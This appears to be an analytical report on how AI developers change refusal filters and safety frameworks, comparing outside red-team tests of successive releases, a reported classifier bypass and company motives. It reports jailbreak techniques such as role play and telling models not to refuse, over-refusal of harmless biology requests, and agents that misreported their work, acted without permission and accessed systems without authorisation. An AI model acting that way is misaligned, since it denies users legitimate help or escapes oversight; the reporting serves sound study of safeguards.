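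### What the law requires when a framework changes

| Law or code | When it applies | Duties when a framework changes |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois' SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028 |
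| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Companies that sign it | Record how and why the framework changed, and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days |

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The law doesn't require a new version to be as strict as the old one. A company can therefore drop a promise to pause if it publishes its reasons, but it must keep that promise while it is in the framework.

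This gives companies a reason to promise less, since every detailed commitment in a framework adds legal risk if the company breaks it. Publishing the frameworks may offset this a little, because customers, journalists and employees can see what a company has dropped.

The Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, and OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. California's attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, would not confirm or deny an investigation. A case might be difficult because the ban on misleading statements about compliance exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and an ambiguous framework makes that defence easier. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under the law.

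Yearly audits could handle ambiguous rules better than penalties do, because an auditor has to decide what a rule means before checking whether the company followed it. The EU Code is faster, since the AI Office receives the unredacted framework within days, whereas in California a company can apply a new rule for up to a month before it has to publish its reasons. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act.

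The companies also use separate documents for legal purposes. Anthropic has its Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI has its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risks including large-scale cyberattacks. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy may meet some legal requirements and that the company will address others elsewhere. If a promise appears only in the voluntary document, a company might be able to remove it without having to justify the change under SB 53, although Anthropic did explain its February rewrite on the day it took effect. Threat modellers who rely on a particular promise should therefore check which document contains it.

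## What outside tests of successive releases show

Companies' own refusal figures are rarely comparable across releases because the companies keep changing their test sets and graders. Outside researchers can avoid this problem by sending the same prompts to an old model and its successor. Few have done so, and most of the studies cover one subject and only two or three releases.

### Eight models, two generations

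The broadest comparison is *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, by Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) of the data company Appen. They tested four models that accept both text and images, and later gave the same prompts to the models' successors. A team of 26 people with experience of attacking AI models wrote the 726 prompts, which concerned illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half combined text with an image, and the other half were text-only versions of the same prompts. About a third of all the prompts used role play, and others claimed a good purpose or told the model not to refuse.

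Raters who didn't know which model had answered scored each response from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). If they gave a 1, they also marked whether the model had simply declined, which Ford and colleagues call a default refusal. Seventeen people gave 47,408 ratings in the first phase, and 12 gave 34,848 in the second.

| Models | Prompts | Successful attacks | Harm score | Default refusals |
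|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | Image | 9% → 27% | −4.37 → −2.94 | 83% → 0.04% |
| | Text | 30% → 26% | −2.27 → −2.99 | 40% → 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | Image | 5% → 19% | −4.73 → −3.53 | 3% → 0.4% |
| | Text | 12% → 20% | −3.67 → −3.44 | 3% → 0.1% |
| Pixtral 12B → Large | Image | 61% → 50% | −0.55 → −1.34 | 0.3% → 0.3% |
| | Text | 63% → 60% | −0.39 → −0.81 | 0.2% → 0.06% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Omni | Image | 47% → 35% | −1.41 → −2.09 | 9% → 19% |
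| | Text | 31% → 33% | −2.16 → −2.16 | 23% → 32% |

The harm score adjusts for differences between prompts and between raters, and a higher (less negative) score means more harmful answers. The refusal figures are also estimates from a statistical model, not simple counts, so very small figures are approximate.

The newer GPT and Claude models gave fewer default refusals, Pixtral gave slightly fewer, and Qwen gave more. The GPT results show that a fall in refusals is, by itself, weak evidence of whether a model has become easier to attack. Refusals almost disappeared on both text and image prompts, but attacks became slightly less successful on text and succeeded three times as often on images. The odds of a higher harm rating roughly halved on text and quadrupled on images.

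OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe completions, so one would expect fewer flat refusals. Its answers may also have been harmful less often than GPT-4o's. If GPT-4o refused 83% of image prompts and gave harmful answers to 9%, then about half of the answers it gave were harmful (0.09 ÷ 0.17). The same calculation for text gives about half (0.30 ÷ 0.60). GPT-5 answered nearly everything, and about a quarter of its answers were harmful. This arithmetic is rough, and GPT-4o may have refused the worst prompts. Still, an attacker using images got more harmful answers from GPT-5.

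The harm scale doesn't show this difference because a flat refusal and a useful, harmless answer both get the best score, 1, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly.

The paper also contradicts itself in places. The text gives the success rate of text attacks on GPT-4o as 4.3%, but the table gives 30%. The table is more likely to be right, since it matches the harm scores and the changes that Ford and colleagues report elsewhere. They also write that Claude refused most often in both phases, but their table shows GPT-4o refusing far more often. If the two models' labels were swapped, the calculation above is wrong, although refusals still fell in both families.

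The change of raters is another possible problem. A stricter second panel would have made all the newer models look worse, but Pixtral improved on both kinds of prompt and Qwen improved on image prompts, so strictness can't explain the whole pattern. Many of the prompts were also fairly mild, such as a request to turn an election meme into an argument that might win over a friend, so the study is weak evidence about help with weapons or serious hacking.

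### Steady families and falling refusals

Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal behaviour varied less within model families than between them, and suggested that one release is a reasonable guide to the rest of its family. Ford and colleagues' results on harm fit this pattern. In both phases, Claude was the hardest family to attack, followed by GPT, Qwen and Pixtral. The gap between the safest and least safe families was 53 percentage points in the first phase, while no family changed by more than 10 points between phases.

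The two studies differ on refusals because Al Hasan and Biswas measured refusals of harmless prompts, while Ford and colleagues measured refusals of attacks. Al Hasan and Biswas compared generations using ToxiGen, a collection of harmful and harmless statements about social groups. A developer can train a model to handle attacks differently without changing how it treats harmless remarks, so one rate can stay flat while the other falls sharply.

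The models differed too. Al Hasan and Biswas downloaded their models and ran them without a company filter, and the Llama models they compared were about the same size. Ford and colleagues used models through company services, and OpenAI had changed its training method between the two GPT models.

The statistical evidence for steady families is also weak (p = 0.07 for refusals of harmless prompts and p = 0.14 for harmful answers). The Llama models gave so few harmful answers that a change would have been hard to detect.

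An older study, *SORRY-Bench* (2024), found large changes within model families. The share of unsafe instructions that Meta's 70B Llama model carried out rose from 12% to 35% between Llama-2 and Llama-3. For Google's Gemini, it fell from 33% to 7% between Gemini-Pro and the Gemini-1.5 models. Llama therefore looked much more permissive on these prompts, although it looked steady on a different set.

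### Three versions of Claude Opus on biology

The most careful repeated test, *RefusalBench*, concerns biology. In May 2026 Weidener, Brkić and colleagues sent 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models, five times each. The prompts came in sets of three that asked for the same kind of work on different proteins. The harmless version used a human protein, the borderline version used one from a dangerous pathogen such as tuberculosis, and the dual-use version used a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. AI judges classified the answers.

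The last column below is Youden's J, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no harmless ones scores 1, and one that refuses everything scores 0.

| Model | Harmless refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 0.671 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 0.667 |
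| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 0.234 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 |
| xAI Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 0.132 |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 |

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 differed on only 6 of 703 matched attempts. Opus 4.7 refused 112 attempts that Opus 4.6 had answered and answered only one that Opus 4.6 had refused, a change too one-sided to be due to chance.

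Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration, not a safety improvement. The change clearly hurt researchers working on human proteins, but whether it also hindered attackers is unknown. All three models already refused every dual-use prompt, so the test could not have shown an improvement there. Weidener and colleagues also didn't try jailbreaks, and resistance to jailbreaks is one of the main reasons a developer might accept more false positives.

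An outsider also can't be sure whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. The judges listed safety policy as the reason for 99.8% of the Anthropic refusals, which suggests a filter with a few standard messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.3% of harmless prompts, almost the same share as Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so one filter may have covered all three. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the refusals to Anthropic's whole service and not to the models' weights.

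If the refusals came from an outside filter, the test of Opus 4.5 measured the filter Anthropic was running in May 2026, which may differ from the one in use when Opus 4.5 came out. The table is good evidence of how Anthropic treated three models in one month, but much weaker evidence of how its policy changed over time. To measure that change, someone would have had to run the prompts at each launch and keep the results.

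Refusal counts also exclude partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17% of dual-use prompts, but in another 64% of attempts it did part of the task and left out substantial elements. It refused far more often when the prompts were openly harmful, rejecting 96% of attempts on a separate set of 15, compared with 1.3% for Llama 3.3. Weidener and colleagues did not assess how much Gemini's partial answers would help an attacker.

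### Cybersecurity results depend on the tasks

The cybersecurity studies mostly test models at a single point in time, but one shows how easily the choice of tasks could mislead someone comparing releases. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 20 web-hacking tasks in two settings, with five attempts at each. One setting used simple demonstration pages, where a refusal was a mistake. The other used realistic pages associated with government, healthcare, power and transport, where the model should have refused.

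| Model | Refused on demonstration pages | Refused on realistic pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared very strict on the demonstration pages but refused nothing on the realistic ones, the reverse of what it should have done. A tester who used only one set of pages would have missed this difference. The two OpenAI models are close to being successive releases, although the Codex model is specialised for programming. Refusals tripled between them on the realistic pages but did not change on the demonstration pages.

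The same problem affects tests of defensive work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests about analysing malware, but none of those about reading logs. The same models would look more helpful on a test with more log analysis.

Tests of Fable 5 showed a similar contrast. In the small test by seconds0, its filter blocked none of 15 exam questions on computer security, whereas Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all of its cybersecurity questions. The exam questions may not have resembled hacking closely enough to trigger the filter. On another test, ProgramBench, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 reached 100%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, so comparing Fable 5 with an older model on that test meant comparing Opus 4.8 with it instead.

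### The same political claim in apps and through the API

Most researchers test models through the API because it is easy to automate, but most people use an app or a website, where a company may add instructions and filters. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, tested models both ways four times between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to rate a claim's scientific credibility from 0 to 100. The claim used ideas from evolutionary biology to support ethnic nationalism, and mainstream biologists reject it.

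Only two models refused. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 attempts on the website but always gave a score of 25 through the API. Opus 4.6 later answered on the website with a score of 15. GPT-5.1 Chat refused only through the API, in 6 of 20 attempts in November and 3 of 20 in February. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Chat, never refused in 20 attempts. If it had kept GPT-5.1 Chat's average refusal rate of 22.5%, the chance of no refusals would have been about 0.6% (0.775²⁰).

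Scarso and colleagues consider refusal the most defensible response, because any score puts the claim on the same scale as established science. But a user who sees a score of 15 learns that the claim has little support, which is arguably more useful than a refusal to rate it. The study tested only one claim with one kind of question, so it can't establish whether these companies relaxed their limits on political speech in general.

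The study by Scarso and colleagues provides good evidence of an unannounced change to Grok 4. In late October, the model's scores on the website ranged from 10 to 92. About two weeks later they had settled at 70 to 75, while the average through the API stayed at 24.8. Between the two tests, on 7 November, Elon Musk reposted a message that cited xAI insiders about an update to Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model. Scarso and colleagues found no official documentation of the update. Grok wasn't refusing in these tests, but the same kind of edit could change refusals, and a tester using only the API would have missed this change.

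Evidence of unannounced changes at Google is weaker because it comes from affected developers' accounts, without a before-and-after test. Techzine reports that developers complained that Google had replaced one model version with another without notice, and that its filters had made apps for abuse survivors unusable.

A claim that Google suddenly tightened the filters in its Gemini app in late August 2026 remains unconfirmed. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) relies on forum posts and app reviews, and it gives two dates for one user's 26-case test. The first, 9 August, is before the supposed update, and the second, 9 September, is the day after the article's own date.

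### When test prompts leak into training

Repeating a test requires fixed prompts, which become less reliable once they are public. They can end up in a newer model's training data, and the model may then handle them better than similar prompts that weren't in the data. This leakage would usually make a new release look better, with more refusals of harmful prompts and fewer of harmless ones. It is therefore unlikely to explain Opus 4.7's extra refusals or the greater success of image attacks on GPT-5, but it could explain some of Pixtral's improvement.

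Weidener and colleagues published their 141 main prompts so that others could repeat the test, but withheld the 15 openly harmful ones. They released a digital fingerprint of each withheld prompt, which lets an approved researcher check that a copy is genuine. Withholding prompts doesn't keep them fully private, since anyone who tests a model through a company's API sends the prompts to that company.

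To check for leakage, a tester can write new prompts of the same kind for each release and run both the old and new prompts on both models. If the newer model improves much more on the old prompts than on the new ones, leakage is a likely reason.

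## New evidence or outside pressure: the cases compared

Outside tests can show that a company has changed what its model refuses, but not why. The companies usually cite safety, while critics often suspect them of wanting to please customers. In one case, the US government openly intervened. These explanations predict different patterns, so comparing the cases gives some evidence about motive that a single announcement can't.

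| Date | Change | Direction | Kind of change | New evidence cited | False negatives published? | Known outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 gets a biology filter | Tighter | Scope | Better results on weapons-related tests | Yes | None |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 learns safe completions | Mixed | Scope, accuracy | Comparisons with refusal-trained models | Yes | None |
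| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex requires identity checks for frequent high-risk use | Tighter | Access | Model passed all three hacking tests | Yes | None |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 reserves large-scale vulnerability research for vetted users | Tighter | Scope, access | Model passed 14 of 15 simulated network attacks | In part | Advisers warned against blocking too much |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 launches with broad filters | Tighter | Scope, threshold | Biology and hacking tests | Yes, for hacking | None |
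| 10 June 2026 | Anthropic makes Fable 5's AI-research limit visible | Possibly tighter | Threshold, if any | None | No | Researchers and other users |
| 1 July 2026 | Fable 5 returns with a new cybersecurity classifier | Tighter | Probably threshold | Amazon's bypass | For one technique | US government |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block ten times more activity | Tighter | Scope or threshold | Better hacking results | Unclear | US government |
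| 7 Aug 2026 | Fable 5's biology filter narrows | Looser | Scope, accuracy | None that the risk had fallen | No | Customers |
| 1 Sept 2026 | Fable 5.1 allows source-code searches | Looser | Scope, accuracy | A weaker model finds flaws about as often | Yes | Customers |
| 3 Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra refuses more jailbreaks and limits flagged accounts | Tighter | Accuracy, access | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Yes | None |
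| 9 Nov 2026 | Fable 5.2 blocks fewer cybersecurity requests | Looser | Accuracy or threshold | None that the risk had fallen | No | Customers |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Fable 5.2's training limits some AI-research skills | Tighter | Model's ability | Signs that AI was speeding up research | Not applicable | None |

"None" in the last column means no publicly known pressure, since a government or a large customer can also complain in private.

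### What each explanation predicts

If evidence drives these changes, we would expect them to follow new tests and to loosen some refusals and tighten others. We would also expect the company to publish both false positive and false negative rates, because it needs both to know whether a change is an improvement. If commercial pressure drives them, we would expect loosening to cluster around launches and benefit paying users, and the company to advertise only the fall in false positives. If government pressure drives them, filters should tighten after an official complaint, even when the finding behind it is minor.

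New models are usually more capable than old ones, so tests of their abilities will mostly give companies reason to tighten filters. A company guided by evidence would loosen a filter for other reasons, such as a more accurate classifier or a rival's model that already gives the same help. The table has eight clear tightenings and three loosenings, which is roughly what one would expect from such a company.

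### Changes that followed tests

The evidence explanation fits Opus 4, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra best. Anthropic and OpenAI added restrictions to these models after capability tests and published figures showing how often their safeguards failed. With Astra, OpenAI also accepted delays. About four weeks before the model came out, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

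But in all these cases the companies tightened refusals, so they don't show what either company does when the evidence favours loosening them. Fable 5.1 is a better case, because test results supported letting it search source code. Anthropic also published the results of outside attacks on the new safeguards, which a company interested only in advertising fewer false positives had little reason to do. But customers were also complaining, so we would expect the same change if Anthropic had been responding only to commercial pressure.

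### Tightening after an official complaint

The July change to Fable 5's cybersecurity filter fits the explanation that government pressure leads developers to change refusals. Officials acted on a bypass, and Anthropic tightened the filter even though weaker models could reproduce the bypass's results.

Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

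- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could obtain it

The Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion. Its other scores are harder to estimate from Anthropic's account.

A shared scale would make future cases easier to interpret. If a developer tightened a filter in response to a jailbreak with a very low score, the jailbreak's danger would be a poor explanation for the change. However, Anthropic began drafting this scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others after the government had forced Anthropic's model offline, so Anthropic has an interest in a scale that makes the episode look minor.

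Government pressure may also become harder to see. Anthropic has promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. If officials object then, the model may launch with a stricter filter, which will look to outsiders like the company's own decision.

Something similar may have happened with GPT-5.6. On 1 July, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had been asked to limit the model to vetted partners. Eight days later, OpenAI published the system card describing the model's much stricter safeguards. But GPT-5.6 Sol was far better than GPT-5.5 at simulated attacks, so OpenAI might have tightened its safeguards even without the request.

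### Loosening under pressure from customers

Anthropic's August change to the biology filter closely matches the commercial prediction. Anthropic advertised the 85% fall in fallbacks but gave no false-negative rate and no new evidence that the model was less dangerous than the company had thought. Customers had wanted the change. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, lists frequent fallbacks on harmless science questions among their complaints, along with Fable 5's price and 30-day data retention.

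The filter also affected public comparisons of models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' main index, mostly science questions, fell back to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis counted those answers towards Fable 5's score, so a broad filter could make the model look worse to potential buyers.

Caution explains why Anthropic kept blocking drug development, and commercial interest doesn't, since drug companies are presumably valuable customers. Looser limits on everyday health and school questions fit either motive, because those questions come from many users and pose little danger.

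The November reduction in cybersecurity blocks also fits the commercial explanation. Anthropic advertised fewer blocks and said the safeguards were as robust as before, but it did not publish comparable false negative rates.

Customers had less success with the AI-research limit. *Behold Mythos!* quotes the blogger Robert Scoble as saying he had "never seen the AI community so angry at a major new model release". Anthropic made the limit visible within days but didn't remove it.

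The influence of rivals is clearer in written policies. Anthropic cited competitors when it dropped its implied promise to pause. But competition doesn't always lead companies to take more risks. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on its models days after Anthropic insisted it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

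### Why launch dates say little about motive

Ten of the 13 changes came with a new model. A company most wants customers at launch, but it also has new test results then, so the timing fits both explanations.

Invented figures can illustrate why a loosening at a launch is weak evidence that sales drove it. If a company driven by sales made 90% of its loosenings at launches, and a company driven by tests made 80% of them then, seeing one at a launch would multiply the odds in favour of the sales explanation by only 1.125 (0.9 ÷ 0.8). A missing false negative rate could be more informative. If the sales-driven company left out the rate 90% of the time and the test-driven company 30% of the time, its absence would multiply the odds by 3. That still wouldn't be proof, because a company may withhold some results to avoid helping attackers.

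The three changes made between launches, all to Fable 5, are more revealing. Anthropic disclosed the AI-research limit, tightened the cybersecurity filter and narrowed the biology filter. Each change followed complaints rather than a finding that the model itself was more or less dangerous than Anthropic had thought. Anthropic might have narrowed the biology filter even without complaints, though, because it had said at launch that it planned to reduce false positives.

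### Launching early behind a broad filter

Anthropic describes Fable 5's broad launch filters as a precaution. Dianne Penn, who heads product management for Anthropic's research and labs, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected fewer fallbacks on harmless requests over time.

Anthropic also explains the change partly by its wish to release quickly. Penn told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that Anthropic had become more confident in its safeguards, but also wanted to make the model available safely "as soon as we could". In August, Anthropic said its objective was to get Fable 5's abilities to "as many of our users as possible, as quickly as possible".

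Anthropic had commercial reasons to hurry. Nolan reports that the launch came just over a week after the company confidentially filed for a share offering, and that Fable 5 cost twice as much to use as Opus 4.8. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release of such a model. None of this proves that it rushed, since it had put many more people to work on safeguards in the meantime.

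A good argument for the practice is that a biologist blocked by the filter is no worse off than if Anthropic had delayed Fable 5, and everyone else gets the better model sooner.

But attackers also get earlier access. A broad filter makes a June launch safer than a narrow one would, but if Anthropic had waited until August, attackers would have had no public model to try in the meantime. The government learned of the Amazon bypass within three days of the launch. That bypass may have been minor, but Anthropic could not have known in advance that the first one would be minor.

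After a launch, the developer also faces more pressure to loosen the filter than to tighten it, because customers complain when it flags harmless requests, while a harmful request it misses may go unnoticed until someone causes harm. Anthropic had already told customers to expect fewer fallbacks. If it couldn't achieve this by making the classifier more accurate, it could still raise the classifier's threshold, which would let more harmful requests through.

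Starting with a very broad filter also makes later improvements look larger. If Anthropic had launched Fable 5 in August with the narrower biology filter, users would have had the same experience from then on, but Anthropic would have had no 85% reduction to announce.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two areas (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

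The decision is good evidence that test results can outweigh commercial interests at OpenAI. The company gave up a planned launch of a more capable model because of internal tests. By its own account, it had already strengthened its alignment thresholds after its agents breached Hugging Face's systems during a test that summer.

However, OpenAI was also under pressure. Beaumont (2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*) reports that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. Releasing a model that tended to act without permission would have been awkward then, whatever OpenAI thought of the test results.

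The decision may also have cost OpenAI less than it appears, because the company had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and still had a new leading model to sell. The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra concerned dishonesty and unauthorised actions, not what users could ask it to do. Cancelling a launch over such problems doesn't show that OpenAI would keep an unpopular filter.

### The allegation in Raine v. OpenAI

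A lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company put commercial interests ahead of safety. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Raine and Raine, in *First Amended Complaint*, allege that OpenAI twice relaxed its rules on self-harm to keep users engaged:

- OpenAI's 2022 guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that".
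- On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced these guidelines with its first Model Spec. On mental health, the new document told ChatGPT to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. It also said that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation".
- On 12 February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it under a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The Model Spec still said that ChatGPT must not encourage or enable self-harm.

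Raine and Raine link the first change to competition with Google. They allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought the GPT-4o launch forward so that it came one day before a Google event, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that OpenAI had made an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement".

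The timing fits the commercial explanation, but companies often publish new rules around a launch. The 2022 rule may also have been narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that Raine and Raine describe. The passage they quote covers requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, and a person who tells ChatGPT that they feel suicidal isn't necessarily asking for such content. Raine and Raine also acknowledge elsewhere in the complaint that, under the Model Spec, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse self-harm requests and provide crisis resources.

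OpenAI could also have had a safety reason for the change. A flat refusal may leave someone in distress without support or a crisis number. That would justify continuing the conversation, but not helping the person self-harm.

The changed rules may not be the main reason ChatGPT failed to protect Raine. The complaint cites the GPT-5 System Card, in which GPT-4o avoided giving self-harm instructions 100% of the time in single-prompt tests, but only 73.5% of the time in longer conversations. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade over a long exchange. The Raines treat this as evidence that OpenAI knew of a dangerous flaw and hid it. But it also suggests that ChatGPT could have failed in long conversations even under the old rules.

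OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that Raine had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint used selected portions of the chats that need more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal.

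These arguments concern the cause of Raine's death, not why OpenAI changed its rules. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that the family's side raised the two Model Spec changes again in its reply. Internal documents from the months before each change would be the best evidence of motive. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's own data showed a sharp rise in conversations about self-harm and other crises after May 2024. If that is true and OpenAI knew it, the February change would be hard to explain as a response to safety evidence. But the complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", which means the family believes it but does not claim direct knowledge of it.

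Legal pressure on OpenAI has since grown. According to OpenAI, a court has combined several mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced their own lawsuits against the company on 14 October 2026. If OpenAI now tightens its self-harm rules, it will be hard to tell whether new safety evidence or the lawsuits prompted the change.

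## What changing filters mean for published capability assessments

A dangerous-capability assessment describes what a model can do, and loosening the filter that limits who can use those abilities does not remove them, though people may start to doubt the warning that came with the filter. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026 without retraining the model, so the abilities it had measured in June were still there.

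### Does loosening a filter discredit the warning?

The argument that loosening a filter undermines a published capability assessment is a dilemma. If a company warned that a model was dangerous enough to need a filter, then loosened the filter on the same model, either the warning was right and loosening the filter is reckless, or loosening it is safe and the company exaggerated the danger.

A third possibility is that the original filter blocked more than the warning justified. Anthropic's evidence for the June biology filter came from predicting how viral shells assemble and from biologists planning research with the model. This evidence did not justify blocking questions about blood tests. Anthropic said at the time that it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". In August it removed blocks that its tests had never supported and kept those on virology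 and molecular design, which the tests did support.

A warning can also combine a claim about ability with one about uplift. Ability depends only on the model, but uplift also depends on what else attackers can use. For example, Fable 5.1's ability to search source code for vulnerabilities adds less danger if Opus 5 finds them about as often, even though Fable's ability hasn't changed.

The dilemma is a fair criticism when a company starts allowing the tasks it called dangerous, for the same users, and can't point to a better classifier, closer monitoring or equivalent help available elsewhere. The company then has to withdraw the warning or explain why it now accepts the risk. Source-code searches come closest to this case. If Fable can find well-hidden flaws that Opus 5 can't, Anthropic has allowed something it said in July it wanted to block.

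Even then, only Anthropic's judgement of the risk is in doubt. The test results would be wrong only if the tests were flawed.

### One set of weights, several scores

Arguments about whether capabilities are exaggerated often go wrong because people compare different configurations. Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5 made this mistake easy. According to a business guide from Brandrums, the table showed the higher of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scores, and the starred rows, including cybersecurity and biology, showed Mythos 5's. The system card is clearer because Anthropic lists the two configurations in separate columns in the main summary and says which one it used for each hacking test.

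| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| BioMysteryBench, hard questions (biology) | 46.1% | Not reported | 40% |
| Working exploits for Firefox | 88.4% | Not reported | 8.8% |

On ordinary programming, the two configurations are almost the same. On Terminal-Bench, the filters sent 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5's score fell. Anthropic gave no hacking scores for Fable 5 because the filter stopped nearly every attempt. On ExploitBench, for example, it flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic therefore treats Fable 5's hacking ability as equal to Opus 4.8's.

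Fable 5's Firefox score of 88.4% overstates how often an ordinary user can get a working exploit. Opus 4.8's score of 8.8%, a tenth as high, is a better estimate for that user, but it is the wrong figure for an attacker who has stolen Fable 5's weights or found a jailbreak that works on long tasks.

How testers count refusals matters just as much. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, Anthropic reports 94.1% for Mythos 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Opus's correct answers account for the whole difference between the two scores, so the filter must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. All three scores are useful, but only the Mythos 5 score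 measures what the weights can do.

Compagna (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, tested Fable 5 in Claude Code on 200 real tasks that involved fixing vulnerabilities. The model ranked in the middle, with working code on 59.8% of tasks and secure code on 19.0%, although it solved four that no model had solved before. These results are useful to a customer choosing a coding tool, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic's warning was exaggerated, because Claude Code passes flagged work to Opus 4.8 and because the warning was mainly about writing exploits, not repairing code.

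OpenAI notes that the exploit scores it published for Astra before launch reflect Daybreak Blue access, "not the default production configuration". The public version of Astra rarely completes a request to write an exploit, so failing to get an exploit from it doesn't disprove OpenAI's results.

The same model name can refer to different weights. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some people had compared GPT-5.5 with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved partway through development. The two were about equally good at hacking, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

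### When a refusal looks like ignorance

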